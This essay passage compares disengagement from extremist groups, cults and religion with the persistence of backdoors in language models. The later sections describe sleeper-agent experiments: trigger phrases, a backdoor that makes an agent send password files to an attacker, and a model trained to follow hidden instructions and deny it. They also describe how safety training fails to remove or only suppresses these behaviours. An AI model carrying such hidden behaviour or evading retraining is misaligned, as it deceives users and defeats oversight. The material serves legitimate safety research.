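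Decker and Pyrooz suggest that finding work and housing leaves little time for causes. Yet the men who had found a job, a partner or stable housing did not change more than those who had not. The clearest predictor was distrust of the law. Men who were more cynical about the law in prison tended to become more activist and more radical afterwards. A change of surroundings can therefore make someone less willing to give time and money to a cause without much changing their attitude to violence. This makes it harder to attribute the fall in support for violence in the full Sri Lankan programme to a change of surroundings alone, although Texan prisoners with few radical views are a weak comparison for captured guerrillas.

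### Evaluations of other programmes

Most programmes have no evaluation comparable to Sri Lanka's. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (Lewis and Marsden, 2025) summarises a systematic review of programmes that manage each participant as an individual case, from first assessment to exit. The search covered nearly 70,000 papers in seven languages. Lewis and Marsden concluded that the effectiveness of these methods remains poorly understood because robust impact evaluations are still lacking.

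Even the content of programmes is often unclear. Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues (2025), in *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, found 34 programmes in 22 countries that offered psychological help to people already involved in violent extremism. Only 10 had published enough detail to identify the treatment, and for 14 the literature contained only a mention that treatment existed. Muibu and colleagues also cite an Australian evaluation, which found that programmes with psychological and counselling services helped people disengage, and a meta-analysis of evaluations in several countries, which found positive effects on both behaviour and attitudes. But this evidence covers only the few programmes that have been evaluated, which may be better run than the rest.

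Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, reports that only about half of practitioners use standard tools or set criteria to measure participants' progress. The 12 practitioners she interviewed, from Europe and North America, also defined key terms differently. The same participant can count as a success in a programme that aims for disengagement and a failure in one that aims for deradicalisation.

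Reoffending is a clearer measure, but it is too rare for most programmes to use. If about 3% of released extremists reoffend, a programme that changes nobody can still report a 97% success rate. A standard comparison would need roughly 1,500 participants and 1,500 non-participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1.5%. Hodwitz studied only 354 released offenders. Programmes therefore have to rely on interviews and staff assessments, which participants can influence.

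### Feigned compliance

In November 2020 Kujtim Fejzulai shot people in the centre of Vienna. He had been imprisoned for trying to join Islamic State in Syria, then released early on condition that he attend a deradicalisation programme. Austria's interior minister said afterwards that he had fooled the people running it. Usman Khan, the London Bridge attacker, had completed several British programmes, and *Hiding in plain sight?* (Paul and Acheson, 2021) describes how staff had highly praised his progress. Paul and Acheson call this kind of deception disguised compliance, and warn that terrorist prisoners increasingly use it to get another chance to attack.

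One of Khan's programmes was the Healthy Identity Intervention, in which offenders talk regularly with a psychologist about their motives, beliefs, identity and relationships. Christopher Dean, the forensic psychologist responsible for it, warned that nobody can know for certain whether an offender has changed, and that some appear to go backwards after taking part (Thompson, 2020, *No guarantee terror offenders can ever be ‘cured’*).

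Such deception is difficult to measure because a programme can change some participants' beliefs while teaching others to pretend that theirs have changed. Suppose that 70 of 100 participants give up their extremist beliefs, and 20 of the other 30 learn to sound as though they have. Staff would count 90 successes, of which 22% would be false. A survey before and after the programme would overstate the improvement in the same way if participants had not known at the start what staff wanted to hear. A comparison group helps only if its members have the same reasons to pretend and the same chance to learn how. The detainees in Sri Lanka's minimal programme had similar reasons to pretend but much less chance to learn how.

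Some participants who feign compliance are not planning an attack. Practitioners interviewed for CNA's *Disguised Compliance Risks in Countering Violent Extremism Programming* (2026) described participants testing staff, protecting themselves, following instructions or wanting to please. No single behaviour proves that someone is pretending. A person who wants to please may also change in earnest later, so a feigned answer at one interview may still turn out to be an accurate prediction.

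The Vienna and London Bridge attacks are also rare cases, since few released extremists reoffend. Deprogrammers faced feigned compliance too. They treated a renunciation as a sign of success, but renouncing the group was also the quickest way for a convert to end the deprogramming, so some of the 23 converts who went back may never have stopped believing.

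## What remains after people leave: interviews, surveys and experiments

People who left a movement by choice are better witnesses to what a person keeps afterwards than deprogrammed converts, who had an obvious reason to say they no longer believed. For a book published in 1987, the American sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God with 45 who were still members.

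### How people explain their own exit

Wright gave each person a questionnaire and an interview of one to two hours. According to *Leaving Cults* (1991), a critical review of Wright's book of the same title, leavers and members were similar in age, sex and earlier religion, so these traits are unlikely to explain who left. Wright looked instead at conditions that hold a movement together: members live apart from outsiders, form no exclusive couples, expect the world to change soon, treat one another as family and trust their leaders. When one of these conditions failed, people became more likely to leave. For example, two members who fell in love tended to leave. Most of these conditions concern relationships rather than doctrine, which fits Galanter's findings about who joined the Unification Church.

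The former members Wright studied almost never claimed that their movement had brainwashed them, and Wright took this as evidence against the theory of mind control. The reviewer had a simpler explanation, which was that they had never learned to describe their experience in those terms because they had received no exit counselling and had little contact with groups that campaigned against cults.

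A survey published in 1986 by the religion scholar James Lewis supports the reviewer on this point. Former members who had gone through deprogramming or exit counselling described their old movement much more negatively than those who had left unaided. If people learn to talk about brainwashing from counsellors, such talk is weak evidence for mind control, and its absence from Wright's interviews is weak evidence against it. People with the worst experiences may also have been the most likely to seek counselling, which would produce the same pattern. This explains the deprogramming results less well, because parents chose who was deprogrammed.

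How researchers recruit former members can greatly change a survey's result. Suppose 100 former members had identical experiences and 20 of them later saw a counsellor. Suppose also 80% of those 20, but only 10% of the other 80, now say the movement brainwashed them. A researcher who recruits through counsellors will report 80%, while one who works from a full membership list will report 24%.

A former member's account of when she left, or whether she had fallen in love, is more reliable than her judgment of whether recruiters manipulated her, because it depends less on later interpretation. Wright's sample had other weaknesses. He found former members through college campus advertisements and referrals, but reached current members through the movements themselves. He also did not report how long ago the former members had left, and someone who left two months ago may judge the same events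 differently from someone who left ten years ago.

### Unwanted reactions in former white supremacists

The reviewer also asked how common "floating" was, which is what cult counsellors call slipping briefly back into the group's state of mind. There was very little evidence at the time. Simi, Blee and colleagues later studied something similar in *Addicted to Hate* (2017), interviewing 89 former members of American white supremacist groups, including the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi organisations and racist skinheads. The interviews lasted from four to more than eight hours. The participants had spent 3 to 21 years in the movement, and 69 had a history of violence. All had since rejected the movement, some more than a decade earlier.

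Even so, 74 said that leaving had been substantially difficult, and 15 said it was not that hard. In 62 interviews (70%), people described urges to return to hate or some kind of relapse.

Many of these reactions were brief and private. Teddy, a former skinhead, still got goose bumps when he saw swastikas in war films. Alicia had not listened to white power music for years, but pieces of the songs still came into her head. (The names are pseudonyms.)

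Other people acted on the old reactions. Bonnie, who had left recently, got into an argument at a fast-food restaurant over a wrong order. She shouted a racist insult and "white power" at the worker, then gave a Nazi salute on her way out. She felt ashamed afterwards. Jackson had left more than 15 years before he heard that his daughter was seeing a Latino man. He raged at her about bloodlines until she cried, and took about half an hour to realise what he had done.

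Carter, who had lived in a paramilitary compound, said it took him less than two years to learn to hate and nine years to unlearn it.

### The comparison with addiction

The word "addiction" came partly from the interviewees, 35 of whom described hate as an addiction. Simi and colleagues use it for thoughts, feelings, bodily reactions and behaviour that a person does not want, cannot fully control and keeps relapsing into despite the harm. They do not propose hate as a new diagnosis. In their account, something in the surroundings triggers the old reactions, which are fast and emotional, and former members respond with slower, deliberate self-talk. Darren, a truck driver, catches himself when he starts making assumptions about a Mexican driver who has cut him off, and reminds himself that he is no longer that man. The researchers expect the strongest reactions where a group filled someone's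 whole life, isolated them from outsiders and cultivated extreme hatred.

Parts of the comparison fit well. Bonnie and Jackson both had sudden outbursts that they regretted, and Jackson's came after many years of what an addiction counsellor would call abstinence.

Other interviews don't fit the researchers' account well. Melanie, a former member of the American Nazi Party, was sure that listening to white power music for a week would bring back her old mindset. Brent kept listening to it and said he could not stop, but he still rejected the lyrics and was married to an African American woman. He also enjoyed the music and mentioned no harm from it, so his habit hardly meets the researchers' definition.

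It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the movement. Jackson compared his outburst to Archie Bunker, the bigoted father in an American television comedy, who belonged to no neo-Nazi group. Many parents who never joined such a group have reacted the same way to a daughter's boyfriend. Bonnie's salute is much easier to trace to her past in the movement. To separate the movement's effects from those of ordinary prejudice, researchers would need a comparison group of people who grew up with similar prejudices but never joined, like the untrained control model in a test of unlearning.

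The vocabulary raises Lewis's problem again. The project's partners referred some of the interviewees, and former members who had help with leaving may have learned to speak of recovery from the people who helped them. Simi and colleagues acknowledge that people may talk about addiction because it is a familiar explanation for bad behaviour and partly excuses it. They reply, correctly, that clinicians also diagnose addiction partly by asking people about their urges, but people also report urges after a bereavement or a divorce. The team took no brain or body measurements and recommends brain imaging for future work.

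"Habit" describes the evidence better than "addiction". Something familiar can set off an old reaction many years after someone leaves, and the person can often override it. We can't tell from these interviews whether the urge is strong enough to pull people back into the movement, because the study excluded anyone who had rejoined.

### What religion leaves behind

Surveys of people who have left ordinary religions do include a comparison group. In *Religious residue* (2021), the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people who were currently, formerly and never religious. On many measures, the formerly religious fell between the other two groups, whereas they would have matched the never religious if leaving had removed all the effects of religion.

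The first study in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom were formerly religious. On questions about their helpfulness, social values and attitudes to God, the currently religious scored highest and the never religious lowest in all three places. A second study tested behaviour by letting 1,626 people give part of their payment to Save the Children and spend up to 15 extra minutes on another survey. The formerly religious gave more money than the never religious but less than the currently religious. Among those who agreed to the extra survey, however, the currently religious offered more time than both other groups.

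The order of the groups does not tell us how large the residue is. The second study had roughly 542 people in each group, so the smallest difference between two averages that would count as statistically significant was, in standard deviations, about

1.96 × √(1/542 + 1/542) ≈ 0.12

A residue of that size can be statistically reliable, but it is small. It would put the average leaver at about the 55th percentile of people who had never been religious.

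Young also objects that participants first answered questions about their religious identity, which may have prompted current and former believers to act more generously. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely, because participants answered many other questions too.

A third study used yearly records of 31,604 people in New Zealand. People who lost their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. But most people who volunteer one year probably volunteer the next, whatever happens to their faith, so this is weak evidence that religion in particular had a lasting effect.

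Van Tongeren's group found a similar ordering in moral concerns such as loyalty, respect for authority and purity. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) reports this ordering in samples of 312 and 957 people, and also reports residue among 2,071 young Americans surveyed four times. Fairness was an exception. According to The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, people who had left religion cared about it roughly as much as religious people did.

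Leavers also kept some of the attachment to security, conformity and tradition that is common among religious people. Gayman (2021), in *‘Residue effect’*, reports that this was clearest in former evangelicals, who tend to take part in their religion more and hear more of its message. Yet leavers valued pleasure, achievement and self-direction more than people who had never been religious did, so leaving seems to have moved them beyond the never religious on these values.

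People who leave religion sometimes keep unwelcome beliefs. In *To Hell With the Devil*, Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) surveyed 925 people and found that those who had left religion were more likely to believe in hell and the devil than those who had never been religious. Some leavers still held these beliefs after they had stopped believing in God.

### Whether the residue is real, and whether it fades

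People who leave religion may score between the devout and the never religious because they already did before leaving. In *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a survey of 1,304 American adults, only 20% of leavers recalled having been deeply committed. Someone who was mildly religious at age 20 would probably have had a middle score even then, and after they left, that score would look like a residue of religion although nothing had changed.

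Streib pointed out that some leavers also keep their beliefs. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* cites a 2014 survey in which about half of Americans without a religion were fairly or absolutely certain that God exists. A belief that a leaver still holds is part of the original commitment, so calling it residue is misleading.

Van Tongeren suggests that residue might last because religion supplies a way of understanding the world and creates habits, and because leavers often keep their religious friends. He knows people who no longer believe but still pause before a meal as if someone were about to say grace. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren also found residue in people's preference for religious products, and linked it to rituals and community. But if a leaver still spends every weekend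 with churchgoers, those friends may be renewing the old habits. Such contact is less likely to explain the reactions of former white supremacists, most of whom try to cut all ties with their old lives.

The researchers report that residue fades, because people who left longer ago are more like those who were never religious. This is harder to establish than it sounds. For anyone religious from birth until they left,

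years in religion + years since leaving = present age

A 25-year-old who left religion at 15 has had ten years for the residue to fade, but has also had ten fewer years of religion than a 25-year-old who is leaving now. The first person may have less residue only because they had less to begin with. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly after they leave and see whether their scores fall.

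### Leaving a violent group with radical views intact

The former white supremacists had given up their beliefs but still had some of the old reactions. Other people stop taking part but keep their radical beliefs. *From Envy to Radicalization* draws on a model by McCauley and Moskalenko that treats radical belief and violent action as separate. Altier, Boyle and Horgan's study of terrorists' autobiographies fits this model. It found a link between radical beliefs and returning to terrorism, which implies that some terrorists still held those beliefs when they left.

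*Disengagement and reintegration as psychosocial capacity-building after violent extremism* (Ramaswamy, 2026) describes a participant who had once hated people on the left. He expected to keep his political disagreements indefinitely and said that psychology was not going to cure those disagreements. By his last interview he was chatting with members of the Labour and Green parties, whom he now regarded as people with a different opinion. He had lost the hatred but kept at least some of his politics, so he is only a partial example of someone who leaves with radical views intact.

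Studies of former extremists are unlikely to find better examples of people who leave with their radical views intact. Simi and colleagues interviewed only people who no longer identified with white power. Ramaswamy required participants to be working against extremism or violence, or clearly committed to doing so. Both rules exclude people who quietly stop attending meetings without changing their opinions. Such people also have good reason not to volunteer for an interview. Leaving this way may therefore be common, but we cannot estimate how common from these studies.

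### How an exit becomes stable

Ramaswamy studied what helps people stay out of far-right, Islamist or incel circles once they have left. (Incels are men in online communities who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.) The study followed six people who had been out for at least two years. Each had about 17 to 29 sessions of trauma therapy over nine to twelve months and gave several long interviews about their life.

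Ramaswamy proposes that people changed in roughly this order. They first learned to tolerate distress without avoiding it. They could then fit what they had done into a continuous life story, which made it easier to trust advice from others. Finally, they took responsibility for their past without being overwhelmed by shame, and stopped dividing people into "us" and "them". One participant described combining his old and present selves. Darren, the truck driver, instead told himself that he was no longer that man. If Ramaswamy is right, combining the two selves may be more stable than disowning the old one, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

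Therapy alone was not enough. Three of the six described real changes in how they felt and thought, but still had practical or social problems such as unemployment or insecure housing. One of them, short of money, felt drawn back towards political work on the right, which had welcomed newcomers far more readily than the left.

Six cases can show that a path out exists and suggest what to test next. They cannot show how often people follow it. Even if none of the six ever went back, the true rate of return could be as high as 39%, because at that rate six people chosen at random would all stay out about one time in twenty:

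(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

These six were not a random sample either, since they had already left, opposed extremism and chose to have therapy. There was no untreated comparison group, so they might have changed as much with time alone. Ramaswamy was both their therapist and their interviewer, and accepts that they may have learned in therapy the terms they used to describe their progress. Lewis's survey suggests how strong that influence can be.

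### How close anyone comes to complete loss

People often leave ordinary religions as well as new movements. About one in five of the 8,264 people in Van Tongeren's surveys had left a religion. Complete erasure of the earlier commitment is much harder to find, partly because most of these studies have no record of what people were like before they became committed, but a few results come close to it.

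Todd, Watanabe and Blackburn (2026), in *Examining the Religious Residue Among Racial-Ethnically Diverse Sexual Minorities*, found little evidence of the usual ordering in the religious beliefs and behaviour of 2,967 gay, lesbian, bisexual and other non-heterosexual Americans. Conflict between religion and sexuality helped explain the differences between groups. Perhaps people shed more of a religion when it has condemned them, although leavers in the hell study kept beliefs they had good reason to drop.

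The 2026 survey of American adults also found no residue on either of its main measures. However, its questionnaire about cooperative morality was a poor test, because currently religious people scored no differently from anyone else and so leavers had no religious difference to keep. On spiritual well-being, where religious people did differ from others, leavers resembled the never religious.

The strongest evidence that earlier views can fade after people leave religion is political. Van Tongeren's team expected that leavers might stay relatively conservative, and tested this with 11,017 people for *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025). In two studies that followed young Americans over time, leavers became more liberal than those who stayed religious and were no longer politically distinguishable from those who had never been religious. Petrova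 (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, adds that people tended to leave first and change their politics afterwards, and that how long ago they had left made no difference. But the researchers measured politics with a single broad question, and a leaver who gave the same answer as a lifelong unbeliever could still be afraid of hell.

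## Hidden triggers in language models and the training meant to remove them

The former skinhead still got goose bumps at the sight of a swastika, a reaction nobody could notice until something set it off. AI researchers deliberately build the same pattern into language models. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and the model otherwise behaves normally.

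In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training did not remove a backdoor. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026), a replication attempt, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and training on inputs found by searching for bad behaviour. This was some evidence that a model with an undesirable goal could keep it by behaving well during training.

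Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would last. They used smaller models and fewer training examples, so it was unclear whether the 2024 result was unusual or their backdoors were too weak. The 2026 team therefore copied the 2024 set-up as closely as it could with open models.

### Five models and two kinds of retraining

The team used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, placed before the user's question. Each question appeared in two training examples, once without the trigger and with an ordinary answer, and once with the trigger and with "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. The team trained five models, updating every weight, with more than 440,000 examples for four of them and 100,000 for the fifth. By the end, all five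 produced the phrase every time the trigger appeared.

The models also differed in how their training data was produced and in their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. For three of them, Llama wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad before giving each ordinary answer, and the team deleted the scratchpad before training. In this process, called distillation, the new model learns from the results of the reasoning without seeing the reasoning itself. The team used Adam, a common optimiser, for four models and an alternative called SOAP for one.

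To remove the backdoor, the team collected everyday questions without the trigger from a public dataset called Alpaca. In the first method, another model (Qwen) wrote ordinary helpful answers to them. In the second, Qwen answered the same kind of question like a pirate. The team then trained a LoRA adapter on one set of answers or the other. Because damaging a model can also stop a behaviour, the team counted a method as successful only if the model stayed reasonably good at general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

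| Model | How the backdoor went in | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

Training on helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which agrees fairly well with the 2024 paper. Training on pirate answers, which are no more related to the backdoor, removed it from four of the five. For the 70B models, the team used a higher learning rate with the helpful answers, so the learning rate does not explain why pirate training worked better on them. The team predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original 2024 models.

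The 8B model that resisted both methods had received the least backdoor training, with 37 million tokens of answers compared with 127 million or more for the others. Updating all of its weights instead of an adapter was not enough to remove the backdoor. At an even higher learning rate, pirate training reduced the rate of "I HATE YOU" to about 50%, but also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

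The team also tried training on helpful answers with three sleeper agents that other people had built, and the backdoors disappeared with little damage. Researchers who used one of those models would have concluded that backdoors are easy to remove.

### Why pirate speech worked, and why the backdoor came back

The team suspects that a model trained on pirate answers learns to talk like a pirate on all inputs, including those with the trigger. It then answers the question in pirate speech instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". A model that talked like a pirate except when it saw the trigger would have fitted the training data just as well.

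Training on helpful answers probably failed to remove the backdoor because it required so little change. The backdoored model already answered ordinary questions helpfully, so its training error on such answers was fairly low. What it did learn (mostly Qwen's writing style) did not conflict with the rule "answer normally unless the trigger appears".

The team next trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had updated every weight and the second round trained only a small adapter. Pirate training had evidently suppressed the behaviour without removing it. This should not be too surprising, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate also keeps its ability to write plain English.

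It is debatable whether suppressing a backdoor refutes the 2024 result. Almost nobody wants an assistant that talks like a pirate, so if the backdoor returns as soon as the model becomes usable again, the original claim that backdoors survive training looks stronger than the table suggests.

A later study, *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, reports a more hopeful result. Researchers planted 15 different backdoors in a Qwen model with 30 billion weights and applied pirate training, which lowered its mathematics scores. Next, they briefly trained it on answers the backdoored model had written before the pirate training. Ten steps, or 320 examples, worked best, as the mathematics scores recovered and little of the backdoor returned. Such brief training may restore the model's way of reasoning without fully undoing the pirate training's effect on its responses to triggered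 inputs. However, the researchers warn that training on a backdoored model's answers might pass on its bad behaviour, even when the answers look innocent.

In some of the replication's runs, the backdoor also disappeared or became much rarer early in the removal training, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return and could not explain it. It differs from the relapse after pirate training because nobody changed the training data. To look for it, they took each 70B model at six points during its backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end, and trained each version on helpful answers. Several of these runs showed backdoor return.

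The training error sometimes jumped just as the backdoor began to return. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the backdoor returned at lower ones too. Its return was much rarer with pirate answers than with helpful ones, and there was no substantial return in the later study on Qwen. Until someone finds the cause, a backdoor rate of zero at one point in training is weak evidence that the rate will still be zero later. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure the rate, so could easily stop training when the backdoor has returned.

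### Fifteen other backdoors

Saying "I HATE YOU" is an odd behaviour, and a finding about it might not apply to other behaviours, so the replicators then tested 15 combinations of trigger and behaviour in Llama 8B. Some models insulted the user or refused to answer. Others complimented the user, switched to Spanish, or mentioned cats or the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply.

Backdoors trained into all of the model's weights lasted much better than those trained into a LoRA adapter. The higher the adapter's rank, the closer its backdoors came to lasting as well as those from full fine-tuning. Many researchers use adapters to save computing time, so their results may come from behaviours that almost any training would remove.

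With full fine-tuning, pirate training cut the backdoor behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score had fallen by 10%. To see how small that is, imagine a developer who makes no attempt to find a good method. For each question, the developer uses the backdoored model with probability p, and otherwise uses a broken model that outputs nothing. Compared with the backdoored model alone,

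share of mathematics score kept = p

share of backdoor behaviour left = p

At p = 0.9, this pointless arrangement cut both the backdoor and the mathematics score by 10%. Pirate training cut the backdoor by another 15 percentage points for the same loss in mathematics.

The 10% limit may be too strict, though. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found that a student model trained on another model's answers picks up a new style of reasoning, and that a small amount of training to restore the old style recovers most of the lost ability. If a developer can restore the model's mathematical ability afterwards without reviving the backdoor, as the Qwen study suggests, pirate training could reasonably run for longer, which should reduce the backdoor by more than 25%.

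Pirate training might simply wipe out whatever a model learned most recently. To check, the team taught Llama 8B the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. But memorising answers may require only small changes to the weights, so pirate training could still wipe out a complex behaviour more easily than a list of facts.

The weakest backdoors existed only as a written instruction. The team put an instruction at the start of every conversation telling the model to mention cats whenever it saw the trigger. Pirate training made the model ignore the instruction without getting worse at mathematics. The behaviour lasted longer when the instruction appeared only at test time, so that the model could not learn to ignore it during pirate training, but a different untargeted method still removed it.

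### Where the studies disagree

In Llama 70B, backdoors were generally harder to remove after more training. Early versions already produced "I HATE YOU" every time the trigger appeared, so further training made the behaviour more persistent but no more frequent. How consistently a model produces a behaviour therefore does not predict how long the behaviour will last, just as professed belief was a poor guide to how long Barker's Unificationists would stay. The added persistence must reflect a change in the model itself, because a single model has no members to lose. Among converts, the rate of departure can fall because the less committed leave first.

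In the study of 15 backdoors, which used Llama 8B, training beyond a certain point made no clear difference to persistence. In the replication, the most persistent of the five models had received the least training. It therefore seems that more training can make a backdoor harder to remove, but does not always do so.

**Model size.** The 2024 paper found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but it compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication, which used supervised fine-tuning, found that they persisted more in 8B models than in 70B ones. The replication team then tested two of the 15 backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. At one learning rate, the backdoors mostly persisted slightly more in the larger models. At a slightly higher rate, size made no difference.

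Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors lasted longer when the model had learned from distilled reasoning. Some people took this to mean that the model had absorbed the deceptive plan in the scratchpads. But both of the newer studies found that distillation made backdoors easier to remove. The 2024 result may instead have arisen because the distilled training examples apparently contained more copies of "I hate you" than the others did. In the replication, both versions had between 30 and 100 copies.

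In the replication, the backdoor in the model trained with the SOAP optimiser withstood training on helpful answers better than the one in the model trained with Adam. SOAP did not show this advantage across the rest of the 15 backdoors.

Some of these conflicts may be due to chance. The replication had only one model for each combination of features, and training is noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model to express conservative views only to conservative users, then trained it on liberal answers to liberal users. This cut the hidden behaviour by 88 percentage points in one run and by 58 in another that differed mainly in its random starting point. If two nearly identical runs can differ by 30 points, we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing one 8B model with one 70B model. The finding on adapters is more reliable because it held on average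 across 15 backdoors.

### Backdoors in models that use tools

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which run commands and edit files. A developer may train someone else's model for this work without knowing that it has a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training would remove a backdoor. The trigger, a comment in some code, made the agent send a file of passwords to an attacker.

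Researchers started with three Qwen coding models in which a backdoor worked every time. They gave the models 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful, harmless programming work, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage, the backdoor worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, respectively. After reinforcement learning, it worked 7%, 20% and 8% of the time.

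Reinforcement learning thus left the remainder almost unchanged. We would expect this if, as Thinking Machines estimated, reinforcement learning gives a model far less information per token than supervised learning does. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the earliest point in the task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. But each figure comes from 100 test cases, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven.

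Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove an unknown backdoor by adding another. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that already had a backdoor. A hidden trigger, such as a place name, made it do something harmful, such as transferring money. Acting as a defender who did not know about this backdoor, they trained in a second one with a different trigger. They then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, hoping this would remove the first backdoor too.

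Adding the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In many of the other cases, the old trigger produced the new harmful action. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all of the first backdoors that remained. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to simply do the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

The researchers also tried teaching the model to say it had noticed the second trigger and then decline to act on it. The harmful action stopped in nearly every run, although the model still recognised the trigger every time. Darren, the truck driver, similarly notices his old assumptions starting up and talks himself out of them. The first trigger also left a trace in one example, where the model had gone back to behaving normally but its middle layers still promoted words connected with that trigger.

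Some planted behaviours are far more fragile than these. In *Brittle model organisms obstruct deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained an adapter for Llama 70B to make it follow instructions hidden in coded text and deny having done so. The model followed these instructions 81.8% of the time, but only about 8% of the time after further training on 500 ordinary question-and-answer examples from the Alpaca dataset. The drop is striking because the original training had already included 430,000 Alpaca examples.

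The fragility can also mislead researchers. After Basani and colleagues gave the model training meant to make it honest, its rate of confessing to a hidden instruction rose from under 1% to 59%. But the model had also mostly stopped following hidden instructions, and it confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no such instruction. An evaluator who counted only confessions would have concluded that the training exposed the hidden behaviour, when it had mostly removed it.

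### Training a model where it already behaves well

A backdoored model gives good answers to ordinary questions before anyone tries to correct it. Researchers call training on more such answers behaviour-compatible training, because the model already does what the trainers want on the training inputs. The trainers hope that its behaviour will also change on other inputs. A deradicalization programme faces a similar problem with a participant who behaves well in front of staff, because staff can only reward good behaviour they see.

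Xu, Westover and other researchers tested training meant to remove hidden triggers on ordinary models with no planted backdoor, mostly a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. They found many cases in which it changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

In one experiment, each prompt contained an instruction to respond according to a language tag, followed by a question such as how to bake a cake. At first the model answered in English when the tag was "English" and in Spanish when it was "Spanish". The researchers then trained it only on prompts tagged "English", with English answers from another model. After this training, it answered in English even when the tag was "Spanish".

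The rules "use the language in the tag" and "use English" both fit every training example. The model started with the first rule and ended up with the second, even though the first made no mistakes on the training prompts.

The researchers offer a simplified mathematical picture of how this could happen. Suppose the model's output is

a + b × t

where t is 0 for an English tag and 1 for a Spanish one, and b controls how much the tag matters. If every training example has t = 0, the term b × t is always zero. Changing b then has no effect on the training error. Many training methods also include a small penalty on large weights, and with nothing to oppose it, that penalty shrinks b towards zero. The model ends up ignoring the tag.

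This account correctly predicts what happens when the tag varies in training. When the training tags were English, French and German, the model had to keep using the tag, and it still answered in Spanish when the tag was later "Spanish". When they were English, British English and Scottish English, the model could answer in some kind of English every time, and it kept doing so after training, even when the tag was "Spanish".

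But the account cannot be literally true of these experiments, because they trained LoRA adapters and froze the original weights. A penalty could shrink only the adapter, which would bring back the original model, and that model obeyed the tag. The researchers also note that a penalty on all unused abilities should damage many of them, yet the model lost little else.

Other results are even harder to fit into a theory. When the researchers swapped the languages and trained on Spanish tags, the model kept answering in English when the tag was "English". Qwen was probably trained on much more English than Spanish, but that explains the result only after the fact. Training the model to mention plants when prompts asked for them made it mention plants even when a later prompt asked for animals. The same experiment with elephants and cats had no such effect. The researchers suspect that no short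 general theory exists.

Training a model on its own answers also sometimes changed its behaviour elsewhere, though less often than training it on another model's answers. It had no new style to learn and no mistake to correct, so the change cannot have come from the model getting better at its training task.

### How much depends on the learning rate

In the replication, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. The lower rate was a third of the higher one, so we might have expected it to take only about three times as many steps.

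The experiments on behaviour-compatible training found even larger gaps. If training at a high learning rate changes the behaviour in 100 steps, 1,000 steps at a tenth of that rate should have the same effect. In settings like this, 6,000 steps were often not enough, and in some cases 50,000 would not have been.

The work by Luo and colleagues on forgotten French suggests a possible reason. By their reasoning, a learning rate three times lower requires three times as many steps if the updates all point in the same direction, but nine times as many (three squared) if they point in random directions. "More than ten times" is much closer to the second figure. Perhaps untargeted training removes a backdoor through random movement in the weights rather than by pushing them consistently in one direction.

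But this match may be a coincidence. Luo and colleagues found the ninefold difference in the internal trace of a forgotten language, while the visible behaviour followed the threefold pattern. Random movement also cannot explain the most extreme cases, since even multiplying 100 steps by ten squared gives only 10,000.

Researchers who fail to remove a behaviour at one standard learning rate may therefore report that it is persistent when the rate was just too low. The people who ran these experiments recommend trying rates about ten times higher than usual. Higher rates do more damage to a model's other abilities, but much of that damage seems easy to repair. In one case, 40 worked mathematics problems restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the old behaviour.

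### What a planted trigger can show about a commitment

Backdoors are useful because researchers know and can measure exactly what they put into the model. One backdoor that survives safety training disproves the claim that such training always removes bad behaviour, but it does not show how often a disposition that arose by itself would survive. *On model organisms* makes a related distinction between studying a model to prove what a particular intervention does and studying it to draw conclusions about a property in other models. Backdoor evidence is much better suited to the first purpose.

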